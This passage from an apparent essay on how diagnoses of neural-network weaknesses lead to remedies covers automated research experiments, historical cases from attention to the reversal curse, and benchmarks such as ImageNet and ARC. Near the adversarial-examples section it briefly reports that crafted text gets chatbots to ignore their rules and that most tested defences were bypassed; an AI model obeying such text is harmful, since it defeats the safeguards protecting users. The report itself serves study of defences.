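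Execution seemed to be much less of an obstacle here. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet coded its own ideas, 84 per cent of them ran and gave a valid result on the mathematics problem, and 90 per cent did on the speedrun. When GPT-5 coded the same ideas, the figures were 42 and 78 per cent, so even a well-defined idea may succeed or fail depending on which model implements it. A valid result also doesn't prove that the code did what the idea described.

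Si and colleagues separated changes to existing settings from ideas that needed new code. For all three models they used in the search, on both problems, the average new-code idea that ran produced a worse trained model than the unmodified program did. The best ideas were much better than the average, and the system found them by testing hundreds and building on the successes.

After ten rounds, it had cut the speedrun's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, while the best human contestants had reached 2.1 minutes. On mathematics, it raised accuracy from 48.0 per cent to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the best student's 68.8 per cent in a Stanford course with the same assignment.

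Si and colleagues say that automated AI research is held back by the models' ability to come up with effective ideas, whereas Garikaparthi and colleagues had blamed execution. The two conclusions are compatible because the tasks differ. In the automated system, an idea is a change to a program that already works, and a single experiment shows whether it helped, so most of the difficulty is knowing what to try. A ResearchGym project takes hours of connected work, and one broken part can ruin the whole project. Work on a new ability at a frontier laboratory is probably more like a ResearchGym project, though laboratories also run many small comparisons like those in the automated system.

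Ideas and execution are hard to separate even in the automated system. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their software could not carry out many promising ideas. The best mathematics result came from the idea of removing two parts of the standard training method, followed by careful tuning of the settings. That tuning was execution, and without it the idea would have looked less impressive.

They also trained a model to propose ideas, rewarding it for how well each idea performed. The average idea improved, but the best ideas did not. On the speedrun, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the model's 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 by the end. Failed programs received no reward, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated. The model therefore learned to avoid such ideas.

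A laboratory that chose its research directions by early results could discard correct but difficult ones in the same way, unless a conviction like Sutskever's kept its researchers working on them.

The experiment also provides some evidence about neglect. Without searching the literature, the models proposed several ideas that closely resembled papers from the previous three months. One was to mix each word's representation with those of the two or three words before it, similar to a design another researcher had just published. A laboratory with such a system might produce many of the recipes outsiders would suggest. But Si and colleagues could recognise these ideas as important among hundreds of proposals partly because the papers already existed.

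### Hints for better researchers

The four models in the speedrun experiment date from early 2025 or shortly before, and laboratories have released much stronger ones since. Better execution should make hints more useful, but only if the better models could not have thought of the ideas themselves. Suppose a solver who knows the right idea succeeds with probability *e*, and a solver without a hint thinks of it with probability *i*. If no other idea works, the hint raises the chance of success from *ie* to *e*, so

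gain from the hint = e × (1 − i)

In an invented example, a solver has a 0.1 chance of finding the right idea and a 0.1 chance of carrying it out once found. A hint that supplies the idea raises the solver's chance of success by 0.09. If the chance of carrying out the idea rises to 0.8 and the chance of finding it stays at 0.1, the hint adds 0.72. If both chances rise to 0.8, the hint adds 0.16. The weak effects of prose hints in 2025 therefore do not show that hints will stay weak, and stronger models would not automatically make them valuable.

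Both quantities seem to be rising. The automated system's execution rates are high for the problems it was given, and the Anthropic figures on choosing the next research step suggest that models are also getting better at deciding what to try. Repeating the speedrun experiment with a current model would show which is rising faster, at least for small changes to one program. It would be better to use records that contestants set after the model's training data ended, since a newer model has had more chances to see the old ones in training.

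### How these hints differ from a public diagnosis

In both hint experiments, the hint was true and the agent's task was to use it. The researchers therefore fixed the chances of truth and uptake in the formula for time saved at 1, and measured only the gain from using a true hint. If an outsider's essay has a 0.3 chance of being true and builders then have a 0.3 chance of acting on it, as in the earlier example, the expected gain is only 9 per cent of the measured gain, even if nobody was already working on the idea.

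Neither experiment included false hints, so they can't show how much time a mistaken diagnosis wastes. A false hint of the same length would also have shown whether DeepSeek-R1 did badly because the ideas were hard or because any extra text distracted it.

The hints were also far more detailed than most diagnoses. The speedrun's hints were recipes, and ResearchGym's described mechanisms or outlined a recipe. Neither experiment tested a hint that only named a missing ability. In ResearchGym, every agent, with or without the hint, read a statement of the problem and why it mattered, so every agent on the continual-learning project knew which ability was missing.

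In the ordinary runs on that project, therefore, the agents had only the name of the missing ability and some older methods to start from. They tried variations on one familiar approach, and none of the three main runs beat the older methods. Even with the name, the agents did not find the method that the original researchers had found. No group worked without the name, so it is impossible to say how much it contributed.

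Finally, some of the agents failed in ways that a competent engineer would not. In one continual-learning run, Anthropic's Claude Code program started a training job that crashed. The job's log stopped growing at 12:57. Over about the next eight hours, Claude Code checked the log at least six times, noticed that the time had not changed, and decided that the computer was probably slow to write its output. Laboratory teams lose much less time to mistakes like this, so they should benefit more from a true hint than these agents did, unless they have already had the idea themselves.

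## Past diagnoses and what followed them

The agents in those experiments had hours to use a hint that somebody knew to be right, whereas human researchers have had years to act on the best-known diagnoses of what neural networks lacked but had to judge for themselves whether each one was right. For six of these diagnoses, the original papers show how specific the claim was, who made it, who found a remedy, how long that took and whether the remedy's inventors cited the diagnosis.

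### A whole sentence in one vector

In early 2014, neural networks that translated text had two parts. An encoder read the source sentence and updated a list of numbers, or vector, after each word. A decoder then wrote the translation from the final vector alone. In one well-known design, the vector held 1,000 numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, tested two such networks. Both translated short sentences fairly well but did much worse on longer ones. Moses, a conventional translation program, tended to score higher on longer sentences, so length alone did not explain the decline. Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation was that a fixed-size vector had too little room for a long, complicated sentence. But the two networks failed in the same way despite having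 very different encoders, so the researchers also suspected the decoder and recommended work on new decoders in particular.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, got rid of the bottleneck by keeping a separate vector for every word of the source sentence. Before the decoder writes each word, a small network scores how relevant every source word is at that moment and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The decoder then receives the weighted average

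c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

where h₁ is the vector for the first source word and α₁ is its weight. The weights change with every word the decoder writes. To translate "European Economic Area" into French, the network looked first at "Area" and wrote "zone", then went back one word at a time to finish "zone économique européenne". This is attention, the mechanism on which the transformer later relied.

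Bahdanau and colleagues measured the results in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, and the new network did no worse on the longest sentences than on shorter ones. A network without attention began translating a long sentence about hospitals well, but by the end it had turned a doctor's "status as a health care worker" into his state of health.

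The diagnosis allowed for several remedies. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, published by the same group in the same month, proposed cutting a long sentence into clauses and translating them one by one. At Google, Sutskever and two colleagues reversed the word order of the source sentences and reported that their network had no difficulty with long ones. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) later compared several designs and found that attention still worked well on sentences of more than 70 words, but Google's earlier network did not. A deeper network without attention did well at most lengths but also fell behind on the longest sentences.

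Bahdanau and his two colleagues, who proposed the remedy, also co-wrote the diagnosis. They cite the diagnosis, but their remedy went online slightly before it, in the same month. In an email that Karpathy made public in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that he had been sceptical about cramming a sentence into one vector, and had tried another way around the bottleneck before he thought of attention. In the formula's terms, publishing the diagnosis gained no months, because the people who would supply the remedy had already made it themselves.

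### A training signal that fades

A *recurrent* network, such as those early encoders, reads a sequence one step at a time and carries its memory forward. If it makes a mistake at step 100 because it lost information from step 1, training has to pass a correction back through the steps between, and each step multiplies the correction by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the correction remains after 100 steps, so the network learns almost nothing about step 1. If the factor is 1.1, the correction grows nearly 14,000-fold and ruins the network's weights.

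Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem, now known as vanishing and exploding gradients, in a German diploma thesis in 1991. In 1997 he and his former supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published *Long Short-Term Memory*, which cites the thesis and introduces the network design of the same name (LSTM). An LSTM has memory cells whose value is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step, so a correction can travel back a thousand steps without fading. A cell that accepted everything would soon fill with irrelevant information, so the network also learns gates that control when each cell is written to and read from.

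In this case the mathematics of the diagnosis almost determines the main part of the remedy, since 1 is the only factor that neither shrinks nor grows when multiplied by itself. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published an independent analysis of the problem in 1994, in English and in a journal that people in the field read, but they responded by trying alternatives to the standard training method. The design that lasted came from the person who had known about the problem since his thesis.

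Adopting the remedy took much longer than finding it had. Large companies made LSTMs central to speech recognition and translation only in the mid-2010s, when they had much faster chips and far more data. A complete method had been published, with experiments, almost two decades earlier, which suggests that for much of that time the main obstacle was something other than the lack of one.

### The recall gap in models without attention

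Attention compares every word in a text with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Designers who wanted to reduce this computation returned to a memory of fixed size, using state-space models, which update a running summary as they process text. These models predicted text less well than transformers, and nobody knew whether this was because of their design or because transformers had been tuned for years.

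In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two small puzzles to look for the fault. In one, the model had to repeat whatever had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then saw "a" again and had to answer "2". Such puzzles were not new, and Fu and colleagues had a reason to think they mattered, because interpretability researchers led by Catherine Olsson at Anthropic had argued in 2022 that the ability to solve them accounts for most of what transformers learn from the text in front of them.

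Fu and colleagues concluded from the existing designs' failures that those designs lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event and comparing words across the sequence. They built a layer, H3, to supply both. Suppose that "3" follows "a". One part of H3 holds the previous item, and a multiplication lets the "3" through only if that item was "a". Another part stores the "3" for the rest of the sequence, and a final multiplication releases it when "a" appears again. The table gives the accuracy of small models on the puzzles and the perplexity of larger ones on web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

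| Design | Marker puzzle (%) | Pairs puzzle (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |

H3 cut the gap from 3.4 points to 0.4. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, credits H3's inventors with a concrete diagnosis instead of a generic one. But the diagnosis was incomplete. A year after H3, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models on the same data and found that attention models still outperformed those that needed less compute. They then looked at which words the latter got wrong.

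Most of the gap between attention and the more efficient models came from the second word of an unusual pair that had already occurred in the text. For example, if "Hakuna Matata" has appeared earlier in a passage, a model should be able to predict "Matata" after the next "Hakuna". Such words made up only 6.4 per cent of the text, but if the efficient models matched attention on them alone, the gap would shrink by 82 per cent on average. That figure ranged from about 40 per cent for the simplest designs to 100 per cent for some of the better ones. On these words, a transformer with 70 million weights beat a more efficient design with 1.4 billion.

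The older puzzles had not revealed this because they used a tiny vocabulary and had only one question per sequence, while predicting real text requires many lookups at unpredictable distances. The designs that needed less compute mixed words according to patterns fixed in training, so a model that had learned to copy from ten words back would fail when the answer was nine words back. With attention, where the model looks depends on the text itself. Arora and colleagues showed that adding a little of this flexibility, by using attention only where a word pair repeats, closed 97.4 per cent of the gap. They also published a harder puzzle with several questions per sequence.

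Each paper offered both a diagnosis and a remedy, and Atri Rudra and Christopher Ré worked on both papers. Tri Dao, another of H3's inventors, published Mamba with Albert Gu in the same month as *Zoology*. Mamba is a state-space model that selects what to store based on its input text, so Dao, a close colleague, had already found one remedy of the kind Arora and colleagues recommended.

Still, researchers well outside this circle took up the diagnosis. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) uses the published puzzle and software to compare five designs from different groups. *MDN* (2026) also uses the puzzle and describes a rival design, KDA, as specifically optimised for this kind of recall. KDA comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, so at least one builder apparently tried to fix the weakness the diagnosis named. *Anatomy of Associative Recall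 in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) goes further, claiming that the trade-off between recall and speed "drove a generation of linear-attention designs". But two of the three papers it cites in support date from 2020 and 2021, before H3 existed.

The gap has not closed. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that ordinary attention solves every version of the puzzle tested, while several fixed-memory designs reach capacity at about the same number of pairs. Recall can also be improved without changing the design. *Just read twice* (2024) showed that recurrent models recover most of the lost recall if the question comes before the text, because the question can then guide what they store. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* reports that a small model went from chance-level to perfect recall over long distances, up to a limit in length, when its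 training examples gradually got harder. Some of the recall failure that seemed to come from the design may therefore have come from training.

Olsson's paper may be the best example among the six of published work that helped somebody else build. It explained why transformers worked, which showed the designers of state-space models, a rival architecture, what to imitate. It did not diagnose state-space models themselves.

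### Facts that run in one direction

The reversal curse is closer to the situation that troubles Ruthenis, because most of the people who diagnosed it worked at universities or on AI safety. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained language models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. When they gave the largest version of GPT-3 a name and asked for the description, the same order as in training, its answer was exactly correct half the time. When they gave the description and asked for the name, it was never correct, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

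The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Bigger models, paraphrases and extra examples in both orders did not help with the invented facts. But a model could easily reverse a fact given in the conversation, so the fault lay in how training stores knowledge.

Berglund and colleagues only sketched the mechanism. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting B from A, but nothing in that step rewards predicting A from B. If this is right, the remedy is to train the model to predict A from B as well.

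Berglund and colleagues published their paper in September 2023. Unusually, it credits two of the paper's authors with an information hazard review. Other people would have revealed the problem even if Berglund and colleagues had not. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published the same finding a few days later, and a team at Anthropic had found evidence of it by a completely different method. However, Berglund and colleagues coined the name "reversal curse", which other researchers adopted.

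By November, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had cited them, attributed the curse to the training objective, and raised the score on one of their tests by about 70 percentage points with a new training method. In March 2024, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues proposed training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They kept the words within each name in order, so the reversed sentence about Tom Cruise's birth began with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ended with "Cruise". To predict the last word, the model had to learn to produce the son's name from the mother's.

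One version of reverse training raised a model's accuracy on invented facts from 0 to 99 per cent in one direction and from 4 to 70 per cent in the other. The results on real facts were much weaker. Golovneva and colleagues trained small models from scratch with equal compute. Given a celebrity's parent, the ordinary model named the celebrity 0.9 per cent of the time, and the best reverse-trained model did so 3.6 per cent of the time. The reverse-trained model also averaged 47.6 on standard tests, against 49.4 for the ordinary one, because half its training was on reversed text.

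A laboratory short of compute would be unlikely to give up general ability so that its model could recall obscure facts in reverse. Reverse training might suit a laboratory short of text, since it beat ordinary training when both used the same documents. Its value therefore depends on whether compute or text is scarcer, even though the diagnosis was correct and the method worked.

Two years later, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models trained the ordinary way still scored close to zero on four tests of reversal, while models trained by either of two methods that hide words and make the model fill them in did much better. They also confirmed the explanation Berglund and colleagues had sketched. When they never hid the first name in a fact, so that the model never had to predict it, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero. But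 even the successful models seemed to store each fact twice, once per direction, instead of learning that the two statements mean the same thing.

Researchers have published many papers on the reversal curse without settling on a remedy. In 2025, *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* claimed to offer the first design that truly overcomes the problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, criticise earlier remedies for departing too far from normal training. Their own remedy adds trivial sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, and reaches about 50 per cent on reversed questions.

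The strongest models have meanwhile improved by another route, reasoning before they answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Reversed questions were still harder to answer, but the models could pick the right answer from a list just as easily as for forward questions. Reasoning recovered many of the missing facts, with some of the largest gains on reversed questions. Laboratories developed reasoning for other purposes, and this diagnosis probably had little to do with it.

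### A symptom that anybody can reproduce

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, and six colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in December 2013. They showed that a program that classified images correctly would misclassify them after changes too slight for a person to notice. To find these changes, they used the same calculation that trains a network, but altered the pixels instead of the weights. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples.

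A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed a mechanism. An image can contain 150,000 colour values. Suppose a program multiplies each value by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and somebody shifts every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total. No single change is visible, but the total rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 15, which may be enough to change the program's answer.

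This suggested adversarial training, in which the builder creates such images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. It helps, but it requires more computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Thousands of papers have since proposed defences or broken them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on hiding the information that attackers used, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

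Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that the best defended program in 2024 correctly labelled about 74 per cent of a standard set of small images under attack. They projected that more compute would raise this figure slowly, towards a ceiling of around 90 per cent. Undefended programs label about 99 per cent correctly when nobody attacks them.

Carefully chosen text can exploit a related weakness in chatbots and get them to ignore their rules. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against such attacks and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. No general remedy had emerged by 2026.

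This diagnosis came partly from a leading laboratory, anyone could check it in an afternoon, and some of the best researchers in the field took it up. But they still disagree about the mechanism. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the networks rely on real patterns in images that people cannot see. If they are right, the fault isn't a simple defect to repair. A defender must also stop every attack, including ones nobody has thought of, so a defence that passes current tests can still fail against a new attack.

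Image recognition and language models still advanced enormously, so the weakness was not the main limit on what AI could do. Suppressing the finding in 2013 to slow AI down would have achieved very little, and people who rely on these systems would have known less about their dangers.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A person who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks don't explain this. A symbolic system builds both sentences from the same parts by the same rule, so if it can build one, it can build the other. A network might learn either sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks lacked this ability, now called compositional generalisation, because they lacked structured symbols. From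 the late 1990s, Marcus developed the argument with experiments in which simple networks failed to extend a rule, such as "copy the input", to inputs unlike those in their training.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the claim into a test called SCAN in 2017. A network reads commands such as "walk twice" or "run and turn left" and writes out the actions. When the test commands resembled the training commands, networks got over 99 per cent right. When networks trained on thousands of commands with other verbs but saw "jump" only on its own, they correctly carried out about 1 per cent of commands such as "jump twice".

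Some researchers tried the simplest remedy that fit the diagnosis, which was to build symbols into the networks, but the leading laboratories mostly trained bigger networks on more text. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a large OpenAI model 14 examples of how to solve SCAN commands. The model then solved at least 99 per cent of the commands it was tested on, even in a version of the test with commands longer than any in the examples.

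To people who believe in scale, this looks like a remedy nobody designed. The model had learned to combine familiar parts by training on ordinary text and code, without being given structured symbols. If they are right, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about what the networks of their day lacked but wrong about what would supply it, and builders gained nothing by reading them.

Critics can reasonably reply that people supplied much of the structure. The 14 examples used least-to-most prompting, which showed the model how to break a command into shorter ones and translate them in order. With ordinary chain-of-thought examples, the same model scored 16 per cent. SCAN had also been public for years, so the model might have seen it in training. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time, although it could multiply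 single digits and add. Reasoning models have since become much better at such problems, but this hasn't settled the dispute, because one side credits more training and the other credits the step-by-step method.

Once again, the people who had diagnosed a problem most precisely also built a remedy for it. About six years after SCAN and 35 years after Fodor and Pylyshyn, Lake and Baroni published *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each with new meanings for its words, so that it had to practise combining them. The model matched people on such puzzles and nearly solved the "jump" test, but it still failed on sequences longer than those in its training.

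Adding programs to a model's training text, or rewarding it for working in steps, might help it combine familiar parts whether or not anyone at the laboratory has read Fodor. The critics and the believers in scale can therefore both claim credit for the result.

### A diagnosis that may have driven people away

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) proved limits on neural networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. For example, such a network cannot tell whether a picture has an odd or even number of black dots unless at least one of its fixed detectors receives input from every dot. Networks with more layers escape many of these limits, but according to a familiar story, the book persuaded funders and researchers to abandon neural networks for more than a decade.

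The sociologist Mikel Olazaran questioned this in a 1996 study of the controversy. He found that researchers at the time could interpret the proofs in several ways, and argued that the verdict against neural networks owed much to a rival, symbolic approach that was gaining money and authority. Minsky and Papert themselves wrote in 1988 that progress had already almost stopped for lack of adequate theory. No practical method of training several layers was widely known at the time of the controversy.

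The formula counts delay only when a diagnosis is false, but if the familiar story is even partly true, a correct diagnosis can cause delay too. *Perceptrons* was correct about the networks it analysed, and would have caused delay because readers applied it to others. A correct statement that language models cannot do something could slow builders in the same way, if investors took it to mean that no successor could either.

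### The six cases compared

| Diagnosis | How specific | Who found a remedy | Time to first remedy | Does the remedy cite the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per sentence (Cho and colleagues, 2014) | Mechanism, with the decoder also under suspicion | Three of the same four people | None | Yes |
| Vanishing gradients (Hochreiter, 1991) | Mechanism, with mathematics | Hochreiter and his supervisor | 6 years | Yes |
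| Recall gap (Fu and colleagues, 2022; Arora and colleagues, 2023) | Missing abilities, later a mechanism | The same people, then others | None, but the gap remains | Same papers |
| Reversal curse (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) | Symptom, with a sketch of the mechanism | Others, including a co-discoverer | 2 months, but standard training still fails | Yes |
| Adversarial examples (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) | Symptom on demand, with a disputed mechanism | Nobody, beyond partial defences | Still open | Partial defences do |
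| Compositional generalisation (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) | Missing ability, with a disputed mechanism | Lake and Baroni, or scale | About 35 years | Lake and Baroni do; scale owes it little |

The cases in the table are not a fair sample, so they don't show that people with a precise theory should avoid publishing it, even though the fastest remedies followed the most specific diagnoses. A paper with a successful remedy usually opens by describing the problem it solved and citing whoever named it, so later readers learn about both. A diagnosis that leads to no remedy doesn't get this publicity. Suppose that critics publish 100 diagnoses and remedies follow ten. If histories of the field retell eight of those ten and only two of the other 90, then 80 per cent of the diagnoses their readers see will have led to a remedy, compared with 10 per cent of all those published.

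Authors also write their introductions after they know what worked. Bahdanau and colleagues present the fixed vector as a problem and attention as the answer, which explains the idea clearly but does not show that the published diagnosis prompted the work, and in their case it could not have.

People usually discover exactly what is wrong with a design by building it and watching it fail, so they are already in a good position to repair it. This was true of Hochreiter, Bahdanau and the inventors of H3. A quick remedy after a precise diagnosis may therefore show only that a builder made the diagnosis, and it is little evidence of how fast builders would respond to an equally precise diagnosis from an outsider. Berglund and colleagues come closest to being outsiders. Other researchers acted on their paper within two months, but a rival group had the same finding within days, and more than two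 years later the usual way of training language models still had the fault they described.

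## Benchmarks and prizes that turn a diagnosis into a target

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A popular one can give builders a reason to work on a weakness they would otherwise have left alone. Berglund and colleagues gave the reversal curse a memorable name and a simple test, but no prominent leaderboard ranked models by it.

Suppose a critic thinks chatbots cannot learn from corrections. She writes 500 office tasks in which a user corrects the chatbot on Monday and gives it a similar job on Tuesday, and she counts how often it gets Tuesday's job right. She and the builders no longer have to agree on what "continual learning" means, because anyone can run the test. If she publishes scores of 12 per cent for one company's chatbot and 19 per cent for another's, a manager or investor who could not follow the theory can see which is ahead. An engineer with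 an idea for a remedy can try it and see whether the score improves. If the critic also releases some of the tasks with their answers, the engineer can train a chatbot on them, or pay people to write thousands more like them.

The critic has still only described a symptom, and the 12 per cent doesn't explain why the chatbot forgets. In the formula for time saved, her benchmark mainly raises the chance of uptake, without making her diagnosis any truer.

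A benchmark can also make the search for a remedy much shorter. In the earlier example with unreliable tests, builders had 40 research directions to try, and a test of the right one had only a 50% chance of showing that it was right. They needed 60.5 tests on average. If a better benchmark raised that chance to 90%, they would need about 25. That saves 36 tests, nearly as many as the 45 that a correct shortlist of ten would save, and the benchmark's author doesn't need to know what the remedy is.

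### ImageNet and the crowd around a dataset

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Li's diagnosis was that computer vision researchers paid too much attention to algorithms and too little to data, so their programs weren't exposed to how varied the world looks. ImageNet supplied both the missing data and a test.

An annual contest that began in 2010 gave programs 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories and five guesses for each test picture. The best program was wrong 28 per cent of the time in the first year and 26 per cent in the second. In 2012 AlexNet, the network that Sutskever built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Most of the leading entries a year later used similar networks.

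The contest gave researchers enough data to train a large neural network and a comparison that sceptics had to accept. Nothing in it suggested using neural networks, and few of the early entrants did. Similar networks had already won smaller contests in 2011, on traffic signs and handwriting, so the field might have adopted them within a few years even without the contest.

Researchers gather around successful datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and two colleagues examined which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Within most kinds of task, papers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, though less so in language processing. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all the uses counted. A benchmark that becomes popular can evidently steer a lot of work, but most never become popular. Researchers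 may also choose a dataset only because their rivals have reported results on it, whatever they think of the weakness it measures.

### Chollet's diagnosis becomes a prize

Chollet published his diagnosis in 2019, when he worked at Google. He thought deep-learning systems applied skills they had already learned and did not adapt to problems that were really new. To measure the difference, he made a set of puzzles called ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The solver usually sees three pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has two attempts at applying the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice should help little. The puzzles require only notions that small children have, such as objects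 and counting. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

For several years the puzzles had no visible effect on the laboratories. OpenAI's models scored 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in prizes and a grand prize for any team that reached 85 per cent under tight limits on computing.

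They wanted to change what researchers worked on. Chollet told Patel that month that OpenAI had probably set AGI back by five to ten years, because it had led the laboratories to stop publishing and had drawn everyone towards language models. He was deliberately trying to redirect researchers, which Ruthenis fears doing by accident, so ARC is an unusually good test of whether it can be done. The prize also pays for methods, since ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, requires official competitors to share theirs openly.

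Six months later OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, it scored 75.7 per cent within the foundation's spending limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet said no earlier GPT model had shown such an ability to adapt to new tasks.

OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, about 300. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, so this broke no rule, and OpenAI staff said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model that OpenAI had not trained directly on ARC, and it scored about 53 per cent at its medium setting. The missing ARC training might explain some of the drop, but ARC Prize reported that the released model also had less computing power per question and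 that OpenAI had tuned it for chat. Separating these causes would require testing the same model trained with and without the 300 puzzles, and OpenAI has not published such a test.

The prize came too late to suggest the method used in o3. That model followed o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had shown in September 2024, and press reports of the project behind o1 go back to November 2023. At most, the prize gave OpenAI a reason to include some puzzles in the training and to put the result at the centre of its announcement.

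During 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores in the documents released with their new models. By then the foundation had released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues found signs that models had already learned the format. The researchers presented the grids as numbers and never mentioned colours, yet a model's written reasoning assigned the correct ARC colours to the numbers. This doesn't prove that anybody deliberately trained a model for the test, since ARC puzzles are common online.

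Chollet and colleagues also changed their diagnosis. They now accepted that reasoning models could adapt to new problems to some extent, but only where training had given them enough knowledge of the subject. They called for new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. They judged that higher accuracy on the puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but that solving them as efficiently as people do still required new science.

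The results of the next contest fit their judgement about accuracy. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24 per cent in 2025. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent, and four teams scored above 85 per cent, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning group's press release. Her system used open-source AI and had no access to the internet.

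### ARC-AGI-3 and the settings of the test

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to press keys, see what happens and work out what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, lists four abilities they require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal and planning how to reach it. People solved all 135 games.

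The score depends on the number of moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

score = (human moves / AI moves)², with a maximum of 1

A model that takes 20 moves where the reference player took 10 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. At release, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37 per cent. After the foundation revised its results in April, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent. Scores then rose very quickly.

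| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's own settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, revised April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3, on the public games only |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
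| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | Not reported |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A harness is the program that shows each screen to the model and passes its chosen move back to the game. In July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained how much depends on the harness in the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, did so badly on simple puzzles. ARC Prize had studied 160 runs of two earlier models and found three recurring kinds of mistake, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports. Bigio and Sanders wrote that this analysis inspired them to look at Sol's attempts.

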